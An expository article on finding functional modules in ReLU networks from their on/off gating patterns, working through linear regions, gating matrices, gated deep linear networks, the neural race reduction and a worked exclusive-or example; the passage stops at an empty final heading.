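# Finding functional modules in neural networks from their gating patterns

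## How ReLU neurons act as gates

A functional module in a neural network is a part of the network that does a distinguishable share of its computation. One way to look for modules is to record which units are active on which inputs, then group the units that switch on and off together. This approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by working out what each of its components computes. The method relies on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common building block of neural networks that either passes its signal on unchanged or blocks it.

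### Layers, weights and gates

A neural network turns one list of numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel in an image) into another (such as a score for each thing the image might show). It does this in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation, $h$. The neuron applies an activation function to $h$ and sends the result to the next layer. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons. Training sets the weights and biases through many small adjustments that reduce the error on example data. Nobody chooses in advance what a hidden neuron will respond to, so researchers have to work it out after training.

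The ReLU activation function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A pre-activation of 3 gives 3, and a pre-activation of −2 gives 0. The same rule works as a product:

$$\text{ReLU}(h) = \text{step}(h) \times h$$

where step(h) is 1 if $h$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, build their theory on this identity. The factor $h$ is a plain weighted sum. The factor step(h) is a gate, which lets the sum through or blocks it. All of the network's nonlinearity sits in the gates, since a stack of layers without them would collapse into a single weighted sum.

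*Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019) points out that a ReLU neuron uses the same weights to determine whether it is on and what it outputs if it is, so its gate and its value cannot be set independently. The inputs that turn the neuron on therefore all lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of signals it receives, and there are many conceivable on/off records it cannot produce.

With the gates fixed, the whole network is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a small example with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The first layer has pre-activations $x$, $y$ and $-y$, and outputs $p$, $q$ and $r$. The second layer's pre-activations are $-p+q-r$, $q$ and $r$. The network's output is the second layer's first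 output minus its second plus its third.

When $x=1$ and $y=2$, the first layer computes 1, 2 and −2, so its gates are 1, 1, 0 and it outputs 1, 2 and 0. The second layer computes 1, 2 and 0, its gates are also 1, 1, 0, and the network's output is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. Every input with $y > x > 0$ opens the same gates and gives the output $-x$. When $x=2$ and $y=1$, the first layer's gates are unchanged, but the first neuron in the second layer computes −1, so its gate closes. The output is still −1, but the network is now computing a different linear function, $-y$ instead of $-x$.

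In matrix form, with $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ for the weights, the example network computes

$$f(x) = A_3 D_2 A_2 D_1 A_1 x$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ have the gates' 1s and 0s along their diagonals and zeros elsewhere. Fix the two $D$ matrices and the product is one matrix.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh expand the same product as a sum over paths. A path runs from one input through one neuron in each hidden layer to the output, so a network of this shape has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 paths. A path contributes its input times the product of its weights if every gate along it is on, and nothing otherwise. For $x=1$, $y=2$, eight of the 18 paths have all their gates on, and for $x=2$, $y=1$, four do.

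Lakshminarayanan and Singh then tested how much of what a network learns is in its gates. They used fixed gates from one network to switch the neurons of a second network, whose weights started from random values and trained as usual. On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, gates from early in the first network's training gave worse results on new images than a kernel method that stands in for an infinitely wide network. Gates from late in training beat that method and did about as well as an ordinary ReLU network. They conclude that almost all the information the network learns is in the gates. That is a strong claim, since the second network still had to learn its own weights, but the experiment is a good reason to think that a record of the gates is worth studying.

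### Linear regions, and how many there are

The inputs that open the same set of gates form a region of the input space, and within that region the network is a single affine map. These regions are usually called linear regions, but Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of the term in the literature. Their example network has three to seven regions, depending on the definition. It has seven distinct sets of open gates but only three distinct functions ($0$, $-x$ and $-y$), because different sets of open gates can produce the same map. The definition based on gates is the relevant one for finding modules. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives each region a binary code, with a 1 for every neuron that is on, and later work groups similar regions by comparing these codes.

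Sixty neurons could in principle produce $2^{60}$ regions, about a billion billion, one for each combination of neurons being on or off. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted the combinations that occur in flat two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks training on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The count was roughly half the square of the number of neurons, which would be 1,800 for sixty neurons. It dipped a little during training, then recovered, and never grew exponentially.

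This result supports the idea of a few modules less strongly than the paper's title might suggest. Nobody can read 1,800 linear maps, and that figure covers only a slice of the input space. Hanin and Rolnick's bound grows with the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and for a network with fewer neurons than that, the bound is no better than the count of all possible on-off patterns, which is $2^{60}$ for sixty neurons. So geometry alone does not keep the number of gating patterns small. If a handful of them is enough to describe a network, the structure of the data and training must be responsible.

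### The gating matrix

In practice, researchers record the gates only for the inputs in a dataset. They store them in a gating matrix, which has one row per neuron and one column per input, with a 1 where the neuron is on. Suppose a network has six hidden neurons in one layer and the dataset has six inputs, two from each of three contexts A, B and C. A context might be the kind of question the network has to answer about an object.

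| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table has four distinct rows, so there are four types of neuron. Neurons 1 and 2 are always on, neurons 3 and 6 are on in contexts A and B, neuron 4 is on in A and C, and neuron 5 is on in B and C. The table also has three distinct columns, one for each context, so there are three types of input.

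The phrase "few gating patterns" can therefore mean few rows or few columns, and the two counts can differ. For example, four types of neuron, each either on or off, could produce as many as sixteen types of input. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase in both senses. Its stated aim is to copy a ReLU network with a gated linear one, called a Rectified Linear Network, using as few gating patterns as possible, where a pattern is the set of gates for one input. But its algorithm for finding the gates groups neurons, so a pattern there is one type of neuron's record across all the inputs.

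Grouping neurons whose rows are identical loses nothing. If neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, outgoing weights $a_j$ and gate $g_j(x)$, then, leaving out biases, the network's output is

$$\sum_j g_j(x)\, a_j\, (w_j \cdot x)$$

Neurons 3 and 6 have the same gate value on every input in the table, so their two terms merge into one matrix, $M_{AB}$, with one gate. The always-on neurons merge into $M_{all}$ in the same way, and neurons 4 and 5 supply $M_{AC}$ and $M_{BC}$. The network computes $(M_{all} + M_{AB} + M_{AC})\,x$ on an input from context A, $(M_{all} + M_{AB} + M_{BC})\,x$ on one from B, and $(M_{all} + M_{AC} + M_{BC})\,x$ on one from C. Each of the four $M$ matrices is a pathway, a linear route from input to output that is either on or off as a whole, and each is a candidate module. They are only candidates because the table leaves out the weights, so neurons 3 and 6 could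 do quite different things with the inputs they share, and because an input from outside the dataset could activate one without the other.

Real gating matrices have many more rows, and few of them match exactly, so researchers group rows that are nearly alike. K-means clustering sorts the rows into a chosen number of groups, k. It puts each row in the group whose average row is nearest, recalculates the averages, and repeats until no row moves. In a gating matrix, each average, or centroid, is a list of fractions. An entry of 0.5 means half the neurons in the group were on for that input.

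### Why look for groups of neurons

Neuron 3 in the table is on in both A and B. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, meaning that a neuron responds to several task variables or contexts instead of one. A monosemantic neuron responds to one recognisable concept, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a nearly monosemantic language-model neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Black and colleagues show a clearly polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

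A neuron can have mixed selectivity without being polysemantic, although Black and colleagues treat the terms as two fields' names for the same thing. For example, if A and B are two kinds of question about the same set of animals, a neuron that is on for both may be computing something simple that both kinds need.

For years, polysemantic neurons were the main reason researchers gave up on neurons as the unit of explanation. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still cites polysemanticity as the reason to study directions in a layer's activation space. This argument has weakened considerably in the past year, at least for language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as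 the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate concepts. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant role, though some are polysemantic.

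Part of the disagreement is over what counts as one concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but its effect on the model's output is simply to promote the word "John". Judging neurons by their effect on the output, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

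The number of neurons involved is now the better argument for studying neurons in groups. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model needs on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its prediction error within 2.9% of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the figure rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even a correct label for every one of those neurons would not explain what the model did with the token. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If many neurons share a gate, a description in terms of pathways would be far shorter than one that lists neurons, whether or not each neuron has a clear meaning of its own.

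Many current language models have no strict on/off gates. The neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied use a smooth function, SiLU, instead of a hard step, and they compute the gate and the value from separate weights. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) still describes such a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed direction added to the model's state with a strength that depends on the input. The idea of a gate therefore still applies, although the exact algebra of 1s and 0s holds only for ReLU networks.

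The approach's usefulness depends on whether researchers can find the modules, confirm that they are real, and interpret them. Finding them is difficult because real gating matrices are noisy and researchers can group neurons, inputs or pieces of the weights. To test whether the modules are real, researchers can check whether removing one damages a particular part of what the network does, or whether a simpler network built from them behaves like the original. Even real modules may be hard to interpret, because a group of neurons may do a specific job that matches no concept people have a word for.

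## Gated linear networks and how fast their pathways learn

Describing a ReLU network as a set of linear pathways also makes its training easier to analyse. Under certain conditions, researchers can work out exactly how a linear network's weights change during training, which is rarely possible for other deep networks. If each pathway trains like a linear network on the inputs that open its gates, they can use the same mathematics to predict which pathways will grow first, and so which modules the network is likely to end up with.

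### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers of weights and no activation functions. With one hidden layer it computes

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

Without gates, the extra layer does not let the network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the time course of learning for networks trained by gradient descent on squared error.

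Only two summaries of the data matter. The input correlation matrix, $\Sigma^{x}$, holds the average product of every pair of inputs, and the input-output correlation matrix, $\Sigma^{yx}$, holds the average product of every target with every input. When the steps are small, the weights follow

$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^T\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma^{x}\right), \qquad \tau \frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma^{x}\right)W_1^T$$

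where $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises. The expression in brackets is the part of the input-output correlation that the network has not yet learned. Each layer's rate of change also depends on the weights in the other layer, so if both start small, both change slowly at first.

The singular value decomposition splits the input-output correlation matrix into separate relationships, or modes:

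$$\Sigma^{yx} = USV^T = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^T$$

Each mode links a pattern in the inputs, $v_\alpha$, to a pattern in the outputs, $u_\alpha$, and its singular value, $s_\alpha$, measures the strength of that link. Jarvis and colleagues use the example of a network that must list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. If each item has its own input neuron and all four appear equally often, the strongest mode ($s \approx 0.66$) covers what they have in common. The next ($s \approx 0.43$) separates animals from plants. Its input pattern is positive for the animals and negative for the plants, and its output pattern is positive for moving and negative for having roots. Two weaker modes ($s = 0.25$) separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

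If the weights in both layers line up with these patterns, each mode grows independently of the others. Let $a$ be the mode's size in the network's overall map, which is the product of its strengths in the two layers. Let $d$ be the variance of the inputs along the mode's input pattern. If the two strengths start out equal, then

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - ad)$$

and the solution, starting from a size of $a_0$, is

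$$a(t) = \frac{s/d}{1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{s}{d\,a_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

Small random weights start out close to this balance between layers. When the layers are balanced in this way, shallow linear networks have exact solutions, according to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025).

Suppose $d = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.001$. A mode with $s = 0.5$ grows to a size of 0.5 and is halfway there at about $6.2\tau$. Most of this growth happens between $3.1\tau$ and $9.3\tau$, when the mode goes from 4% to 96% of its final size. A mode with $s = 0.25$ gets halfway at about $11\tau$, and it is at only 8% of its final size when the stronger mode is halfway.

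Rearranging the formula gives the halfway time:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{d\,a_0} - 1\right)$$

Halving $s$ therefore nearly doubles the wait. The input variance $d$ and the starting size affect the timing only through the logarithm, though $d$ also helps to set the mode's final size. A starting size ten times smaller would delay the $s = 0.5$ mode by only about $2.3\tau$.

In the animals and plants example, the network would first learn what all four items share, then the difference between animals and plants, then the individual items. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves when they trained a network with a smooth nonlinear activation function (tanh) on a larger hierarchy of the same kind, though they warned that the match probably depends on the problem.

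### Gates and effective datasets

A linear network cannot treat the same input differently in different situations. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, added that ability with the Gated Deep Linear Network (GDLN). A GDLN is a graph in which each node is a layer, or part of a layer, and each edge is a weight matrix that connects two nodes. A node gate switches a group of neurons on or off, and an edge gate does the same for a weight matrix. The activity at node $v$ is

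$$h_v = g_v \sum_{q \,\to\, v} g_q W_q h_{s(q)}$$

where the sum runs over the edges $q$ that lead into $v$, $s(q)$ is the node at the other end of the edge, and $g_v$ and $g_q$ are the node and edge gates.

A pathway $p$ is a chain of edges from an input to an output, and its gate $g_p$ is the product of all the gates along it. The pathway affects the output only for examples on which $g_p = 1$, and those examples make up its effective dataset. Two kinds of correlation matrix summarise it:

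$$\Sigma^{yx}(p) = \langle g_p\, y x^T \rangle, \qquad \Sigma^{x}(j,p) = \langle g_j g_p\, x x^T \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean an average over the whole dataset, including the examples on which the pathway is off. A pathway that is rarely on therefore tends to have weak correlations. The second matrix describes the overlap between pathways $j$ and $p$, and is zero if they are never on together. The gates appear nowhere else in the learning equations, so the network's nonlinearity affects learning only by giving each linear pathway its own data.

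Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a small task. The input is two random numbers between −1 and 1, and the target is the first number in one context and the second in the other. A single pathway that is always on has the input-output correlations [1/6, 1/6] and learns the weights [1/2, 1/2], so it outputs the average of the two numbers in both contexts. This leaves half the variance in the targets unexplained. With a separate pathway for each context, the correlations are [1/6, 0] and [0, 1/6], the weights become [1, 0] and [0, 1], and the network solves the task exactly.

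### The neural race reduction

If the modes line up throughout the network, each weight matrix reduces to a list of mode sizes, and the learning equations shrink to what Saxe and colleagues call the neural race reduction:

$$\tau \frac{dB_e}{dt} = \sum_{p \ni e} B_{p\setminus e}\,(S_p - L_p), \qquad L_p = \sum_{j} B_j D_{jp}$$

- $B_e$ holds the mode sizes in the weight matrix on edge $e$.
- The sum over $p \ni e$ covers every pathway $p$ that runs through that edge. Each one adds a term.
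- $B_{p\setminus e}$ is the product of the mode sizes along the rest of pathway $p$. While these are near zero, the edge barely changes.
- $S_p$ holds the singular values of the pathway's input-output correlations, which is what there is to learn.
- $L_p$ is what the network has learned already. It adds up the contributions of every pathway $j$ that ends at the same output as $p$. $B_j$ is the product of the mode sizes along $j$, and $D_{jp}$ holds the input variances for the examples on which $j$ and $p$ are both on.

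Learning stops when the two terms in the brackets cancel. If one pathway has already learned to produce part of the output, other pathways that are on for the same examples have only the rest to learn. The order in which pathways learn therefore has a lasting effect on what each one does.

Pathways with strong correlations learn sooner, for the same reason that strong modes grow first in an ordinary linear network. In the two-context task, the always-on pathway has a singular value of about 0.24, compared with 0.17 for each of the other two. If all three were in one network and started equally small, the always-on pathway would grow fastest at first, even though it cannot solve the task alone. Being on for more examples helps a pathway only if those examples require similar outputs. In the exclusive-or task, the correlations cancel across the full set of examples, so an always-on linear pathway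 would learn nothing.

The number of pathways that share a weight matrix matters too, because each adds a term to the sum. Saxe and colleagues demonstrate this with a routing task. The network has $M$ groups of input neurons and $M$ groups of output neurons, and on each example it has to carry a signal from one input group to one output group while ignoring the rest. Every route passes through the same hidden weight matrix. In their simulation $M$ was 7 and they trained each input group with four of the output groups, which makes 28 routes. Each input matrix took part in four of those routes, and the hidden matrix took part in all 28. If $B_1$ is the size of a mode in the input and output weights and $B_2$ its size in the hidden weights, then

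$$\tau \frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{1}{M}B_2B_1\left[S - B_2B_1^2D\right], \qquad \tau \frac{dB_2}{dt} = B_1^2\left[S - B_2B_1^2D\right]$$

These equations keep $MB_1^2 - B_2^2$ constant, so if $B_1$ and $B_2$ start small, $B_2$ ends up about $\sqrt{M}$ times as large as $B_1$. In this case the ratio is 2.6, and the simulated weights matched the prediction well.

The same task could also be solved with a private hidden matrix for each route, or with small groups of routes that each share one. With ten input and ten output groups, sharing one matrix among all 100 routes multiplies the rate factor in the equation by 100 for the hidden weights and by 10 for the input and output weights, compared with private matrices. In a network that contains both arrangements, the shared matrix learns sooner and leaves little for the private matrices to learn.

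Because of this preference for sharing, the networks could handle routes they had never trained on once training covered about 40% of all routes. Saxe and colleagues found roughly the same threshold with versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 that they had rotated or scrambled to create up to 10,000 tasks. However, the experimenters also set the gates for the untrained routes, so the networks did not have to discover how to route a signal.

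### What the equation assumes

The race reduction requires the correlation matrices to be mutually diagonalisable, meaning the same input patterns split both the input correlations and the input-output correlations into independent parts. It also requires the network's weights to align with those patterns.

Mutual diagonalisability holds automatically if the data is whitened, meaning that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It also holds in the animals and plants example, where each item has its own input neuron. Most raw data, such as photographs, does not meet the condition. Let $\hat{V}$ be the input patterns from $\Sigma^{yx}$ and $V$ those from $\Sigma^{x}$. Jarvis and colleagues show that when the two differ, an extra matrix, $\hat{V}^TV$, appears next to $S$ in the equations for a deep linear network. The modes then affect one another, and the formula for $a(t)$ no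 longer applies. They expect the reduced equations to remain informative in many cases, since the extra matrix can be small and readable. According to *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026), exact solutions generally cannot be obtained without whitening, even for networks with no gates.

There is good evidence for alignment, but mostly in favourable conditions. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found that networks with small starting weights turn towards the directions that matter for the task before their error falls noticeably. They call this silent alignment and measured it with the network's tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another. In a ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten 0s and 1s, the kernel had aligned with the targets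 by about $t = 50$, and the error began to fall at about $t = 300$. The effect was weaker on unwhitened data, so the two assumptions are likely to fail together.

*Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) offers some theoretical support for networks with fixed gates. It proves that the dominant directions of multiplied matrices align when their singular values are far apart. Assuming this alignment and a particular scaling of the singular values with depth, it derives growth equations like those of a linear network, up to a multiplying factor.

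If the weights align late, the equations can predict the order of events correctly but not their timing. Jarvis and colleagues saw this when they added a second hidden layer to a network that answered questions in three contexts. Across 100 runs, the error fell at different times because the weights aligned at different times, both in the ReLU network and in its gated linear copy. Once the weights had aligned, the relative timing of the drops was consistent.

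Large starting weights cause a more serious failure, because the hidden layers hardly change during training and the modes never separate. When Saxe and colleagues trained the routing network from large starting weights, it learned the routes it trained on but failed on the others.

### Where the gates come from

Saxe and colleagues treat the gates as part of the dataset rather than as something the network learns, so each example consists of an input, a target and a setting for every gate. The race reduction can predict which of the available pathways will grow fastest, but someone has to choose those pathways first. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the gates depend on the weights, so they can change during training.

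Li and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks*, also keep the gates fixed. All hidden neurons in their network share one set of input-dependent gating functions, and each neuron has separate weights for each gate. Their theory gives exact equations for how well such a network generalises when its width and the number of training examples grow in proportion, but it does not describe the time course of learning.

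Even with fixed gates, training can determine which of them matter. Li and Sompolinsky gave each gate access to one part of the input, then trained the network on targets that depended mainly on one of those parts. The network gave more weight to the relevant gates, especially when it was narrow. They also found that networks with many gates behave much like ordinary ReLU networks. This supports using gated linear models as stand-ins for ReLU networks, although a model with many gates can no longer be described briefly.

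The linear theory only partly carries over to ReLU networks. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied whether a network represents a concept in the same direction across contexts, for example whether the difference between squares and circles is the same for red shapes as for blue ones. In their linear model, the final result depends equally on the structure of the inputs and of the targets. In very wide ReLU networks, it depends more on the inputs than on the targets. A theory that predicts from input-output correlations could therefore overstate the influence of the targets, unless its gates already reflect how the ReLU network divides up its inputs.

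Gates can also be learned. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained the gates and weights of a linear network jointly by gradient descent. The network had two pathways and alternated between blocks of two tasks, without being told which task it was on. The gates adjusted faster than the weights, and a penalty kept the gates positive and limited their total size. At first the network relearned each task each time it returned. Later each pathway specialised in one task, and the network switched tasks mainly by changing its gates. Specialised weights made the gates switch faster, and well-separated gates in turn protected the weights from being overwritten. Without the speed difference and the penalty, the network kept overwriting what it had learned.

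These gates take a range of values and change in response to errors over many examples, whereas a ReLU gate is either 0 or 1 depending on the current input. To apply the race reduction to a particular ReLU network, researchers still have to work out its gates separately.

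## Describing a ReLU network with the fewest gating patterns

The simplest way to find the gates for a particular ReLU network is to run it and record which neurons are on. A gated linear network with those gates behaves exactly like the original, but is just as hard to understand. The difficulty is finding an equivalent network with few enough pathways to understand.

### The Rectified Linear Network

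Jarvis and colleagues define a Rectified Linear Network (ReLN) as a GDLN whose gates make it match a given ReLU network on every example at every moment of training:

$$\text{GDLN}\left(W(t),\, G^*(x_i),\, x_i\right) = \text{ReLU}\left(\overline{W}(t),\, x_i\right) \quad \text{for all times } t \text{ and all examples } i$$

Here $W(t)$ and $\overline{W}(t)$ are the two networks' weights at time $t$, and $G^*(x_i)$ is the gate setting for example $x_i$. The two networks must match at every time $t$, so ending up with the same outputs is not enough. The definition covers only the examples in the dataset and does not specify the gates for any other input.

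Every ReLU network has at least one ReLN. One such ReLN is a GDLN with the same layers and starting weights as the ReLU network, and one gate per neuron that is open whenever the matching neuron is on. Each gated neuron then has the same output as the original. The gradients also match, because the slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, just like the gate's value. The weights of both networks therefore change in the same way at each training step. If a neuron in the ReLU network starts to respond to different examples, its gate in the GDLN changes at the same step.

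This copy doesn't help explain the original network. A network with 128 hidden neurons in one layer becomes a gated network with 128 pathways, and the only way to find out which gates to open is to run the original. The construction works equally well for a network that has learned nothing, so we learn nothing about a particular network from being able to copy it this way.

Jarvis and colleagues therefore look for a ReLN with as few unique gating patterns across the dataset as possible, and treat the remaining pathways as the network's functional modules. They judge these modules by whether a simpler network built from a few such pathways learns in the same way as the original. They acknowledge that the approach is useful only if there are few pathways, because many pathways are as hard to interpret as many neurons. The definition doesn't guarantee a small number, so researchers have to check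 for each network and task.

### Exclusive-or with a third input

Jarvis and colleagues illustrate the search with a task that has four examples and three inputs:

| Example | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −Δ | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | Δ | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | Δ | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −Δ | −1 |

The first two inputs form an exclusive-or problem, in which the target is 1 when they differ and −1 when they are the same. No linear function of those two inputs can solve it. If Δ is above zero, the task is easy because the sign of the third input gives the answer. The two classes are 2Δ apart along that input, so when Δ is small, this easy solution still exists but the classes are only slightly separated.

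They compare two sets of gates. The two-pathway network has one pathway that is on for the positive examples (2 and 3) and another for the negative examples (1 and 4). A ReLU network can produce these gates with neurons that respond only to the third input, some when it is positive and some when it is negative. The four-pathway network has a separate pathway for each example and can solve the task even when Δ is zero.

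The speed of each pathway depends mainly on the singular value, $s$, of its input-output correlations. For the pathway that is on for examples 2 and 3, the correlations are

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left([1, -1, \Delta] + [-1, 1, \Delta]\right) = [0,\, 0,\, \Delta/2]$$

so $s = \Delta/2$. The first two inputs cancel out, and the pathway can learn only from the third. The pathway for the negative examples has the same singular value.

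In the four-pathway network, the pathway for example 1 has the correlations

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \tfrac{1}{4}(-1)[-1, -1, -\Delta] = \tfrac{1}{4}[1,\, 1,\, \Delta]$$

The length of this vector is its singular value:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{2 + \Delta^2} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{\Delta^2}{16}}$$

The other three pathways have the same value. Each one learns from all three inputs, but from only one example.

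In both networks, only one pathway is on for any example, so the pathways do not affect one another and each follows the growth formula for a deep linear network. The two networks learn at about the same speed when their singular values are equal:

$$\frac{\Delta}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{8} + \frac{\Delta^2}{16}} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; 4\Delta^2 = 2 + \Delta^2 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \Delta = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 0.816$$

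The four-pathway network is faster below this value, and the two-pathway network is faster above it. The table gives the singular values for several margins and the time each network takes to get halfway if every pathway starts at size 0.001.

| Δ | $s$, two pathways | $s$, four pathways | Halfway time, two pathways | Halfway time, four pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 | never | 9.3τ |
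| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 15.2τ | 8.7τ |
| 0.816 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 8.7τ | 7.9τ |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 6.9τ | 7.3τ |

The times also depend on the input variance $d$, which is $\Delta^2/2$ for each of the two pathways and $1/2 + \Delta^2/4$ for each of the four. (The paper's appendix mistakenly gives a quarter of the second value, but this does not affect $s$ or the crossover.) At Δ = 0.816 the four-pathway network is still slightly ahead because its pathways need to grow less. That advantage matters less when the starting weights are smaller, so the crossover at $\sqrt{2/3}$ is accurate only when they are very small.

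Jarvis and colleagues then trained ordinary ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons and very small starting weights on the same task. They measured how long the loss took to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 at different values of Δ, and compared the full loss curves at several of those values. In each case the ReLU network closely followed whichever gated network learned faster. So when Δ is between 0 and about 0.8, a ReLU network learns a nonlinear solution even though a linear one exists.

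A description of the network with fewer patterns is not always better. At Δ = 0.5, two pathways are enough to solve the task, but they would take almost twice as long as the ReLU network to learn it. The correct description has four pathways, far fewer than the 128 neurons. However, the dataset has only four examples, so this description groups the neurons but amounts to a separate linear model for each example, without capturing anything the examples have in common.

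### What should count as a match

The smallest number of patterns depends on how closely the copy has to match the original. If it only has to give the same answers on the four examples at the end of training, a single pathway that is always on is enough for any Δ above zero, because it can divide the third input by Δ. This would be the shortest possible description, but it would misrepresent how the ReLU network works. Without a bias, no ReLU neuron can be on for all four examples. Their inputs add up to zero, so a neuron's four pre-activations do too, and they cannot all be positive.

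The always-on pathway has a singular value of Δ, twice that of each pathway in the two-pathway network. When Δ is 1, it would learn faster than either network that Jarvis and colleagues compared. The idea that the fastest gating wins can therefore hold only among gatings that a ReLU network can produce. A search for the fewest patterns needs the same restriction, or it may return gates that no ReLU network could have.

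The definition requires a match throughout training, which rules out many false descriptions. On a different task, in which the network answers questions in several contexts, Jarvis and colleagues argue that only one set of gates reproduces the ReLU network's loss curve, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the neurons. But two networks can have the same loss and give different outputs, so matching loss curves is weaker evidence than the definition requires. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge this and also compare samples of the two networks' outputs. In practice, someone who has only the finished network cannot check how it behaved during training.

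For most networks, the realistic aim is a match within some margin of error. Jarvis and colleagues plot the gated copy's error against the number of patterns it uses, and choose the number beyond which adding patterns reduces the error little. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) had earlier reduced the number of regions of input space instead. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, they listed the linear model for each gating pattern that occurred on the training data, and found that large networks often had regions containing a single training example. To shorten the list, they merged those regions into larger ones nearby and combined connected regions whose linear models had similar coefficients.

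Merging similar linear models gives a shorter description of what the network computes but makes it harder to tell which parts of the network are responsible. Two regions can have nearly the same linear model even though different neurons are on in each, so a merged region may not correspond to any particular set of neurons, which makes it a poor candidate for a module.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in *The Sign Code* on how much error in the gates is acceptable. They split each neuron's output into its sign and its size, then disturbed one while preserving the other. They tested four activation functions in each of two kinds of image classifier: a plain feedforward network and a residual network, which has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. Flipping a random 20% of the signs in every hidden layer reduced accuracy to about chance in all eight cases.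 When they replaced every size with a random number but kept the correct signs, the residual networks still classified 93–95% of images correctly. The plain ReLU network lost about 36 percentage points but stayed well above chance.

This suggests that a description with many wrong gates will fail, but the 20% limit doesn't carry over directly. Flipping the sign of an active ReLU neuron gives it a negative output, which a ReLU can never produce, so it does more damage than closing the gate would. The flips were also random, whereas a method that groups similar neurons would probably make most of its mistakes on neurons close to their thresholds, where the output is small whether the gate is open or closed. The error in the network's outputs therefore measures a description's quality better than the percentage of correct gates does.

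### How many patterns trained networks use

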